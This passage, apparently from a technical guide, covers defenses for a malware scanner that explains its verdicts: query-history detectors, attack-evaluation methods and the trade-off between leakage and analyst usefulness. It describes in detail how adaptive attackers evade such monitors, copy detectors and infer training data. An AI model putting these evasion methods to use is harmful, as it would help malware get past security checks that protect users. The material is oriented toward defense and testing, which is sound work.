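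An attacker who knew little about the detector evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time, but evaded the earlier stateful defenses at least 60% of the time in most cases. MalProtect detected the attacks after two to seven queries, depending on the dataset. A stronger attacker, who had the detector's training data, evaded MalProtect at most about 20% of the time. The table shows the stronger attacker's average evasion rates across the six detectors.

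| Dataset | No stateful defense (peak) | Simple distance test | PRADA | 2019 defense | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| DREBIN | 91% | 71.3% | 62% | 69.9% | 6% |

MalProtect's numbers are for the better of its two versions. PRADA, which was designed to detect model extraction, checks whether the distances between queries follow a bell curve. It did fairly well on Windows programs but flagged many harmless files. The comparison may be unfair to the earlier defenses, because Rashid and Such had to adapt them from images to malware. For example, they removed the image encoder from the 2019 defense and replaced tests like Blacklight's with a simple count of differing features.

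MalProtect was also tested against an adaptive attacker who knew everything about it. The attacker changed fewer features at a time and removed some, so that the queries looked more varied and more ordinary. This didn't raise the attacker's success rate much, and sometimes lowered it. But the test covered only one strategy against one underlying detector, so other adaptive attacks might still work. It also used only the Android datasets, because attackers can't remove features in the Windows dataset.

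MalProtect leaves for future work an attack in which the attacker waits for old queries to drop out of the history. It describes this as less practical because the attacker would have to know how long the history is, but an adaptive attacker does know that. The history held 10,000 queries in the tests, and a service with 10 million submissions a day would fill it in 86 seconds. Keeping a whole day's queries would require a history 1,000 times as long. The slowest check in the tests took about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the history's length, so a check could take seven to ten minutes without a faster search.

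Memory should be less of a problem, though the published figure is too low. Rashid and Such report 0.08 megabytes for 10,000 queries, or 8 bytes each, which isn't enough to list a typical file's features. At a more plausible 100 bytes per query, a day's queries would still take only one gigabyte.

### Detection against false alarms

A looser similarity test catches more attacks and also flags more honest customers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, try to calculate how good the compromise can be. In their simplest model, the defense rounds each of d features to a whole number and flags a query only if all the rounded features match an earlier one. The attacker adds random changes with standard deviation β. If F is the false-positive rate, the detection rate D satisfies

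$$D \le 1-\bigl(2-2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta})\bigr)^d(1-F),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The bound is true but much weaker than it should be. The term raised to the power d is the probability that every feature changes by more than 0.5. The proof needs the probability that at least one does, since a single change is enough to prevent a match. The corrected bound is

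$$D \le 1-\Bigl[1-\bigl(2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta})-1\bigr)^d\Bigr](1-F).$$

With 10 features, β = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the printed version allows a detection rate of up to 99.999%, but the corrected version allows at most 2.3%. Requiring an exact match is therefore almost useless against changes of this size.

Hooda and colleagues prove a more general bound for real defenses, which accept approximate matches. The bound is of little use at the false-alarm rates a scanner could tolerate, because cutting false positives from 1% to 0.1% tightens its central term by less than 1%. Their experiments with Blacklight and PIHA are more informative. Detecting more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and larger changes by the attacker made this trade-off worse.

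Larger changes also hurt the attacker in these experiments, because he was estimating a gradient by comparing nearby inputs, and the estimate gets worse as the inputs move apart. But if a product releases gradients, he doesn't have to estimate them and can avoid sending the nearby queries that the defense looks for.

The false-positive rate in the general bound is for one pair of queries, whereas a product compares each new file with its whole history. If two unrelated files match with probability q, a history of N files causes a false alarm with probability

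$$1-(1-q)^N \approx Nq,$$

as long as Nq is small and the matches are independent. To keep false alarms at 0.1%, an account history of 500 files needs q to be at most 2 in a million. A shared history of 10 million needs 1 in 10 billion. Sharing the history across accounts stops an attacker from hiding behind several of them, but requires a much stricter similarity test.

### Ten million submissions a day

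Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is high for a large service. With 10 million submissions a day, it produces 10,000 false flags. If 500 of the submissions belong to attacks and the defense catches 450 of them, only about 4% of the flags identify attacks. Checking each flag for five minutes would take about 870 hours a day, or 109 eight-hour shifts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a rate below 0.1%.

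False alarms will also be more common than tests on random files suggest, because harmless software often comes in many versions with nearly the same features. A company may compile its program every night with a new date and a few changed functions, release it in 20 languages, or put a different license key in each customer's installer.

Malware comes in families for similar reasons. Criminals reuse code and generate many variants with the same tool, then send them to many companies at once. If the companies submit what they receive, the scanner gets hundreds of similar files from different accounts. This looks like one attacker using many accounts, although every submitter is a victim.

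The hardest case is a software supplier whose program the scanner has wrongly flagged. The supplier removes whatever looks suspicious and submits the file again, perhaps several times, until it passes. A malware author does the same, so the scanner's maker can't tell the two apart from the query history. The maker needs other evidence, such as a verified business identity or a manual examination of the program.

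MalProtect's tests don't show how common these false alarms would be. Rashid and Such report false-positive rates close to those of the underlying detector, but they filled the query history with randomly chosen training files. A maker should test with several weeks of its own traffic instead, including nightly builds and waves of related malware. It can first remove exact duplicates by returning the stored answer, which gives an attacker no new information.

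### Using the order of the scores

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang try to distinguish harmless near-duplicate queries from attacks by their scores. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. Pictures from a fixed security camera are also nearly identical, but their scores should vary without a trend.

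The defense first collects groups of at least 15 similar queries, using a loose similarity test with secret random choices. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether scores are correlated with earlier scores in the sequence. For n scores and a correlation of ρ between neighboring ones, the simplest version is

$$Q=\frac{n(n+2)}{n-1}\,\rho^2.$$

If 15 scores fall in equal steps from 0.96 to 0.82, ρ is 0.8 and Q is 11.7. Without a real trend, a Q that large would occur about 0.06% of the time. Lee and colleagues flag a sequence if this probability is below 2.5%. If the scores only fluctuate and ρ is 0.1, Q is 0.18, which is ordinary. The maker can run this test even if customers never see the scores.

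Across five attacks on image classifiers, the average results were:

| Defense | Attack queries detected, small pictures | False positives, small pictures | Attack queries detected, ImageNet | False positives, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The 6% rate is an average across attacks, and the highest rate for any one attack was 9%. Lee and colleagues define this rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so it depends on how many attacks the test contains and would be much higher on a service where attacks are rare. They also tested 100 sequences of successive camera pictures. Their defense flagged none, while Blacklight flagged at least 96 with its default settings.

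In Lee and colleagues' trials, which used 20 images from each dataset, the 2023 adaptive attack didn't succeed against the new similarity test within 50,000 queries. This is encouraging, but they may have run a weaker version of the attack. Their version succeeded against Blacklight only 35% to 55% of the time on ImageNet and never on the small pictures, while Feng and colleagues had reached almost 100%.

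Attacks may also be harder to detect with software than with camera pictures, because a program's score could rise steadily for innocent reasons, such as developers adding a feature every week. The defense needed about 20 queries on average to detect an attack on small pictures and 45 on ImageNet, so an attacker who used the explanations to finish in ten queries would escape it.

### Fewer queries to notice

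The same problem arises with model extraction. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews some attacks that needed fewer queries because they used explanations. A single gradient is enough to copy a linear detector, so there is no sequence of queries to detect.

Clearing the query history regularly also becomes riskier when an attack needs few explanations. Li and colleagues suggest clearing it every day or two. They estimate that an attacker who waited for a daily reset before each step would need about three years to finish even the fastest attack they considered. But an attacker who needs only 20 explanations and requests one a day would finish in 20 days.

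Some copying attacks may still leave recognizable patterns. Magara and colleagues describe a search that repeatedly halves the gap between two inputs with different verdicts, so its later queries lie close together and a similarity test might detect them. But *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that monitoring methods like PRADA work best on large numbers of structured queries and may fail when an attacker imitates normal use.

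An attacker can also mix his queries with ordinary ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that PRADA and a similar defense, SEAT, treat an account as either entirely innocent or entirely hostile. A stolen customer account, however, contains both kinds of traffic.

These defenses also miss signs that a user is following the explanations. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) notes that PRADA and SEAT examine only what users submit, not the answers they receive. A maker could check whether each new file changes precisely the features that the last explanation named. This might reveal an explanation-guided attack after two or three queries, but it would also flag a supplier who is fixing a false alarm. The studies of history detectors above didn't test this idea.

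### Responding to a flagged request

The response affects how much the attacker learns and how much a false alarm costs an honest customer.

| Response | What the attacker can learn | Effect on an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | The defense has detected him | Loses the product |
| Refuse the query | This file resembles an earlier one | Gets no verdict |
| Return "malicious" | Possibly nothing | Gets a false alarm |
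| Delay the explanation | Little, if delays are common | Has to wait |
| Withhold only the explanation | The request may be suspicious | Gets a verdict but no reasons |

Refusals can reveal information about other customers if all customers share one query history. Suppose a malware author sends a new program to a single company and then submits it to the scanner himself. If he gets a refusal, he learns that someone has already submitted a similar file, so the company has probably found his program.

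MalProtect avoids visible refusals by calling every flagged file malicious, so the attacker may think that his changes haven't worked. But this turns each false flag into a false malware alarm. At 10,000 a day, false flags would add up to 0.1 percentage points to the scanner's false-alarm rate, as much as EMBER's baseline allowed in total. Li and colleagues also considered returning misleading answers, but chose rejection because misleading answers take more work and could accidentally be correct.

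For explanations, a milder option is to return the normal verdict but replace the top-5 list with a category label. A customer who triggers a false alarm then still learns whether the file is dangerous. The maker can also restrict the history check to requests for explanations. If customers request them for 2% of 10 million files a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% affects 200 requests a day instead of 10,000. An attacker may notice that the list is missing, but this is a less obvious sign of detection if the product also shows category labels for other reasons, such as a used-up budget.

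Delays work best against attackers who need one answer before they can choose the next query. If each explanation takes an hour, an attack with 20 such steps takes at least 20 hours, which gives the maker time to investigate. An attacker who works on 50 programs at once still gets 50 explanations an hour, so a delay doesn't replace a budget. Analysts could probably wait a few minutes for an explanation of a routine alert, since Sophos's analysis already takes that long, but an hour would be too long during a break-in.

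The maker could also choose explanations that help an attacker less. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) considers a service that must explain every unfavorable decision, such as a refused loan. The goal is to find explanations that are faithful to the model but make it slower to copy. A scanner could use such explanations for flagged accounts if analysts still find them useful.

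Chen, Li, Lee and their colleagues, as well as Rashid and Such, tested attackers who saw verdicts or scores but no explanations. Their detection rates therefore don't show how well a history detector would protect a product that explains its verdicts. None of these researchers tested delaying or withholding only the explanation, so a maker who chooses either response has to measure how much it slows an attacker and how much it hinders analysts.

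## Testing the defenses against an attacker who knows them

Researchers have tested most of these defenses one at a time, often against an attacker who didn't know about them. A product usually combines several, so its maker needs an acceptance test for the whole release, using the same verdicts, explanations and limits that customers will get. The test should measure how much the explanations help an attacker who knows the defenses, and how much they help an analyst.

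### Choosing the asset and the baseline

The maker first writes down the asset and what a successful attack on it would produce. An attack on the detector could produce a copy of it or malware that gets past it. An attack on the training data would reveal whether a given file was used, and an attack on a submitted file would reveal the file's features.

The next step is to run the attack with and without explanations. Oksuz and colleagues define marginal leakage as

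$$\Delta = M(o, e, K, Q) - M(o, K, Q),$$

where M is the attack's success, o the verdicts or scores, e the explanations, K whatever else the attacker knows and Q the number of queries. For a copying attack, they recommend plotting the copy's agreement with the detector against the number of queries. A single final figure can't show whether explanations saved the attacker ten queries or a million.

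The maker can easily set the baseline too low by taking an attack designed around explanations and removing them. What remains may be a poor attack, which would make the explanations seem more harmful than they are. In the crop-classifier test described earlier, an attacker who calculated the useful values himself did slightly better without explanations than with them. The maker should therefore also run the best prediction-only attack it can find, and subtract whichever baseline is higher.

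### Building the adaptive attack

The test needs an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defenses and all their settings. This attacker should train the attack on hardened explanations. An attack trained on the original explanations may fail only because the numbers in the hardened ones differ from those in its training data.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows how much an attacker's knowledge of a defense can matter, though it doesn't concern explanations. It tests membership inference on tokenizers, which split text into pieces for language models. One defense removed revealing pieces from the vocabulary and reduced a naive attack's AUC to 0.548, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Two attacks adapted to the defense reached 0.653 and 0.694.

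For membership tests, *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) adapts LiRA, an attack that tests whether a file was in the training data, to each defense. The attacker trains many models of his own, some with the target file and some without, and fits a bell curve to the scores each group gives the file. He then checks which curve better fits the real product's score. If the file's log-odds average 6.0 when it was in the training data and 4.0 when it wasn't, each with a standard deviation of 1, then a score of 5.8 from the product is about five times as likely for a file that was in the training data. A maker could extend this attack by using a few numbers from the explanation alongside the score, and by applying the product's defenses to every model the attacker trains.

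The attacker should also be able to repeat requests, submit near-identical files and pool several accounts. The comparison attacker, who sees only predictions, needs the same accounts and query limits. Otherwise, testers will blame the explanations for leakage that came from extra queries.

Finally, the maker should train one version of the attack on verdicts, one on explanations and one on both, and keep the strongest, because more input doesn't always improve a particular attack. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which explanations revealed sensitive attributes better than predictions did, but adding predictions to the explanations sometimes made the attack worse.

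The maker should test separately whether an attacker can manipulate the explanations. The attacker should target the list that the analyst will see, after any smoothing or grouping, and the maker should score each file by its worst variant. Baniecki and Biecek also list attacks that tamper with the data behind the explanation but not the model. For example, if strangers can add to the files that SHAP uses to fill in unknown features, the test should let the attacker do so too.

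### Leakage and usefulness for one service

A hypothetical scanning service could release verdicts only, the top three features with each labeled "strong" or "weak", or full attributions. The asset to protect is the detector. The test attacker tries to get 1,000 malicious files past it without breaking them, and can make 20 requests per file from each account. The table shows how the result for the top-three policy changes as the test gets stricter.

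| Attack on the top-3 policy | Success with the lists | Success with verdicts only | Marginal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for full attributions, one account | 6% | 8% | −2 points |
| Retrained on the lists, one account | 11% | 8% | 3 points |
| Retrained on the lists, ten accounts | 19% | 12% | 7 points |

A maker that stopped testing after the first row would conclude that the lists are harmless. The comparison below shows the three policies after retraining and pooling. Triage accuracy comes from a trial in which analysts saw the same hardened explanations as the attacker.

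| Policy | Attack success | Marginal leakage | Triage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only (V) | 12% | 0 points | 70% |
| Top three with bands (B) | 19% | 7 points | 79% |
| Full attributions (F) | 41% | 29 points | 80% |

```
Marginal leakage (points)
30 |                     F
25 |
20 |
15 |
10 |
 5 |                   B
 0 | V
   +------------------------
     70        75        80
     Triage accuracy (%)
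```

The short list adds 9 points of accuracy and 7 points of leakage, while full attributions add only one more point of accuracy and another 22 points of leakage. The short list looks like the better choice, but both measurements are uncertain. With 1,000 files per policy, the 95% confidence interval for the short list's leakage runs from about 4 to 10 points. The maker should set a leakage limit before the test and compare it with the upper end of that interval.

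The accuracy figures are less certain. If 29 analysts judged 20 files under each policy, as in the trial planned earlier, their accuracy with full attributions could be anywhere from 5.5 points lower to 7.5 points higher than with the short list. The test gives a good reason to avoid the extra leakage, but it doesn't prove that analysts lose no accuracy with the short list.

The plot also doesn't account for attackers who manipulate the explanation. Suppose analysts correctly judge 74% of doctored malicious files when they see only the verdict, but 52% when they also see a misleading short list. The list then raises accuracy by 9 points on ordinary files and lowers it by 22 points on doctored ones, so it lowers overall accuracy if more than 29% of files are doctored. If an error on a doctored file does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the list does more harm than good once about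 4% of files are doctored.

### The prediction-only floor

An attacker can ignore explanations, so his best attack with them is at least as good as his best attack without them. In this example, withholding explanations lowers his success rate from 19% to 12%. It can't lower the rate further, because he can still learn from the verdicts. If 12% is too high, the maker has to change the verdicts, the query limits or the detector itself.

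This argument compares the best possible attacks, but a test includes only the attacks somebody has built. That is why the first row of the earlier table could show −2 points. A negative result means that the attack used the explanations badly, not that explanations protect the detector. The attack's designer could have ignored the explanations and reached 8%.

The attacker must also get the same number of verdicts under both policies. Under the points system described earlier, a customer who takes only verdicts gets 20 times as many as one who takes a top-5 list with each verdict. A maker that withdraws the lists but keeps the points allowance could therefore help an attacker whose method works better with many verdicts.

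The argument also holds only if attackers can't get the withheld explanations elsewhere. If an attacker can read them in a customer's stolen tickets, switching off the explanation endpoint doesn't reduce his success to the prediction-only baseline.

Finally, the detector has to stay the same, because retraining it, as some defenses do, also changes how much its verdicts leak. *TIER* (Sharma, Fok and Thing, 2026) defends image classifiers against an attack that hides the pixels an explanation ranks highest or lowest and records how the model's confidence falls, which tends to differ for training images. During training, TIER hides the top 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels and penalizes large changes in the prediction and uneven drops in confidence. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the attack's accuracy from between 79% and 87% to about 59%, where guessing would score 50%. A maker that used this defense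 would have to measure a new prediction-only baseline, because the old one was measured on a different model.

A product that gives no explanation eliminates the risk that an attacker will falsify one, although he can still try to change the verdict.

### When fidelity, stability and low leakage conflict

Anyone who has the full attribution vector can work out the top-3 list from it. The best attack on the full vector must therefore be at least as good as the best attack on the list. If the list appears to leak more than the full vector in a test, the attack on the full vector was too weak.

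This is consistent with the finding by Oksuz and colleagues that richer explanations don't always leak more, because they mostly compared different kinds of explanation, and an attacker can't necessarily calculate one kind from another. They also found cases where extra detail helped attackers. Returning several varied counterfactuals made models easier to copy, and returning heat maps for several classes made pictures easier to reconstruct.

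In one study, however, explanations computed by altering the input revealed less about which records were in the training data than raw gradients did. LIME and SHAP values for individual pixels also gave too little information to help the AUTOLYCUS attack copy image models. Even the same kind of explanation can leak very different amounts from one test to another. An attack based on the distance to a counterfactual identified 5.13% of the training records in one credit dataset at a 1% false-positive rate, but did little better than guessing in several other tests. Makers therefore have to test explanation methods, because how detailed they look isn't a reliable guide to how much they leak.

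Making explanations faithful conflicts with limiting leakage when the detector's behavior is what needs protecting. An explanation that helps an analyst predict how the detector will score other files also helps someone copying the detector. The conflict is weaker for training data, because a product can accurately report that its detector looks for process injection without revealing which training files led the detector to do so.

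TIER's results are hard to interpret on this point. One faithfulness score, which ranged from 0 to 0.11 without the defense, fell to between −0.07 and 0.04 with it. Sharma and colleagues say they intentionally traded pixel-level fidelity for privacy, but the original scores were so close to zero that they are little help in judging how much fidelity there was to lose. Sharma and colleagues also report that, for most methods, the explanations with and without the defense had a cosine similarity above 0.80. If all the values are positive, that can be a weak result, since two unrelated sets of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

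An explanation's fidelity can conflict with its resistance to manipulation when the detector changes abruptly. For example, an exact report of the two-signal detector's gradient must jump when the gradient does. Because smoothing the explanation would hide this jump, a faithful explanation can be stable only if the detector is trained without the sharp bend.

It is easy to find explanations with only two of the three properties.

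| Explanation | Faithful | Hard to manipulate | Low leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights of a linear detector | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same sentence for every file | No | Yes | Yes |
| The leading category when two are nearly tied | Yes | No | Yes |

An explanation can still have all three properties. If one category accounts for most of a file's score, the category's name is an accurate explanation that is hard to change with a small edit and reveals only a few bits. The maker can also reduce the harm from leakage, for example by limiting the detector's weights.

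A defense can also reduce detection accuracy, which Ezzeddine and colleagues treat as competing with both privacy and the quality of explanations. TIER, for example, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84% to 77%. A scanner's maker would have to count the extra missed malware and false alarms before calling such a defense a success.

### What each defense guarantees

The table lists what is proven for each defense and what the proof leaves open. "None" means that the evidence comes only from tests.

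| Defense | Proven guarantee | Asset | Main assumptions | What an adaptive attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding explanations | The best attack does no better than with verdicts alone | Detector, training data, submitted files | Same verdicts and limits; no leaked explanations | Use verdicts, or derive explanations from them |
| Top-k lists, bands, categories | A limit on the bits in each answer | Whatever the explanation describes | A fixed set of possible answers | Combine answers, or use the few bits that matter |
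| Local noise on attributions | A limit of e^ε on how far one answer can shift the odds | One file's attributions | Bounded attributions; a shared budget for repeats and similar files | Learn about the detector from many different files |
| Differentially private training | The same kind of limit for one training record | Training data | Explanations don't reread the training files | Copy the detector, or reconstruct submitted files |
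| XRand | A limit on what the random ranking reveals | The detector's top features | Independent swaps; the proof doesn't cover the finished explanation | Use the many exact attributions, or the evidence of malice |
| Clipping, masking, tuned noise | None | Training data | Future attacks resemble the tested ones | Retrain on hardened explanations, or average repeats |
| TIER | None | Training data | Future attacks resemble the tested ones | Train his own models with TIER and learn the new pattern |
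| Per-feature smoothing certificate | Small changes can't alter a certified line | The explanation | A Euclidean limit on changes; enough noisy copies | Make ordinary edits that exceed the limit |
| Training for stable attributions | Usually none for a given file | The explanation | The training search found the harmful changes | Find a change that the search missed |
| Limited weights | A minimum number of features to change | The verdict | A linear detector | Change many features in one edit, or alter the explanation |
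| Scores that can't fall | Added features can't clear a flagged file | The verdict | The attacker only adds features | Remove or disguise features, or alter the explanation |
| Query budgets | A cap on answers per account | Detector | Only the maker's servers compute answers | Pool accounts, or need fewer answers |
| Query history | None against explanation-guided attacks | Detector | Attack queries look alike or follow a trend | Vary the queries, or finish early |
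| Access limits and deletion | None | Submitted files | Recipients don't pass reports on | Read a forwarded copy |

None of these guarantees covers both leakage and manipulation, unless the product gives no explanation. Combining two defenses doesn't automatically combine their guarantees. For example, adding private noise to the attributions doesn't protect the choice of which five to show. The maker should therefore write down the guarantee for the final answer the server sends.

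For the rows marked "None", a good test result can expire when somebody invents a better attack. That happened to history detectors in 2023.

### Signs of a false pass

The most obvious warning sign is that the designers tuned their defense against the same attack they used to test it. Ben Hmida and colleagues chose DeepLeak's settings this way, and Sharma and colleagues set the strength of TIER's penalty using a classifier that followed the same method as their test attack.

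Chance alone can make the chosen setting look better than it is. Suppose an attack finds 1% of the training files under each of the 20 settings that the maker tries. If each trial uses a fresh sample of 1,000 training files, the lowest result will typically be about 0.5%, so the maker will seem to have halved the leakage even though that setting is no better than the others. Testing the chosen setting on files that played no part in the choice would reveal the mistake.

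DeepLeak's comparison has a related problem. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran the attack on the original explanations with 20 random seeds, then used the three seeds with the highest leakage to test the hardening. Some of those seeds probably ranked highest by chance, so their leakage could have fallen on a rerun even without a defense. The effect is probably small compared with DeepLeak's largest reductions, but it matters when the maker is choosing between two similar defenses.

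A defense can also reverse the difference an attacker relies on instead of removing it. Before TIER, hiding the top 10% of pixels changed predictions more for training images than for other images. With TIER, it changed them less for training images, and the separation between the two groups rose from 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). An attacker who kept using the old rule would fail, but one who knew about TIER could reverse the rule.

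The 0.9 may describe averages over groups of images, because for single images it would let one threshold classify 95% correctly, and the reported attack reached only about 59%. Still, Sharma and colleagues' own tests found a statistically significant difference between the groups when 40% of the pixels were hidden, so their claim that the groups become indistinguishable is wrong. They also don't mention an attacker who trains his own models with TIER. In their internal audit, they did train an attack on the defended model's outputs, and it still reached an AUC of 0.69 on CIFAR-100.

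Averages can hide a serious leak. Aerni and colleagues imagine a defense that publicly reveals whether one person's record was in the training data, but nothing about anyone else's. An attack that identifies this record with certainty and guesses about the others would find 0.104% of 25,000 training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Guessing about every record would find 0.1%, so the attack looks like guessing even though that one person has no privacy.

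Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend measuring leakage on the most exposed records. Finding these takes a lot of computation, so they add "canaries", artificial records that resemble the most vulnerable ones, and run the attack only on those. A team that builds a malware detector could do this in a test version, using unusual programs of its own. It would put a random half of them in the training data and check how many of that half the attack identifies from their explanations. The result measures leakage in the worst cases, so it isn't directly comparable with an average from another paper.

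They applied this approach to five published defenses without formal guarantees and found that the original tests had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five balanced accuracy and measured privacy better than well-tuned private training with very little noise. These defenses protected models that don't give explanations, so the factor of ten may not apply to explanation defenses. However, the tests of explanation defenses have some of the same weaknesses.

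A defense can also look good because it is compared with a weak one. Sharma and colleagues compare TIER with private training at ε = 100, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84% to 40%, and they report that smaller values made the models untrainable. Yet Ben Hmida and colleagues trained on the same kind of images at ε = 8 and lost only about 10% in accuracy. Aerni and colleagues' version reached at least 88% accuracy, though with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Sharma and colleagues used only 10,000 training images, which may explain part of the gap. A maker should tune the competing defense until its accuracy is close to that of the preferred one before comparing how much each leaks.
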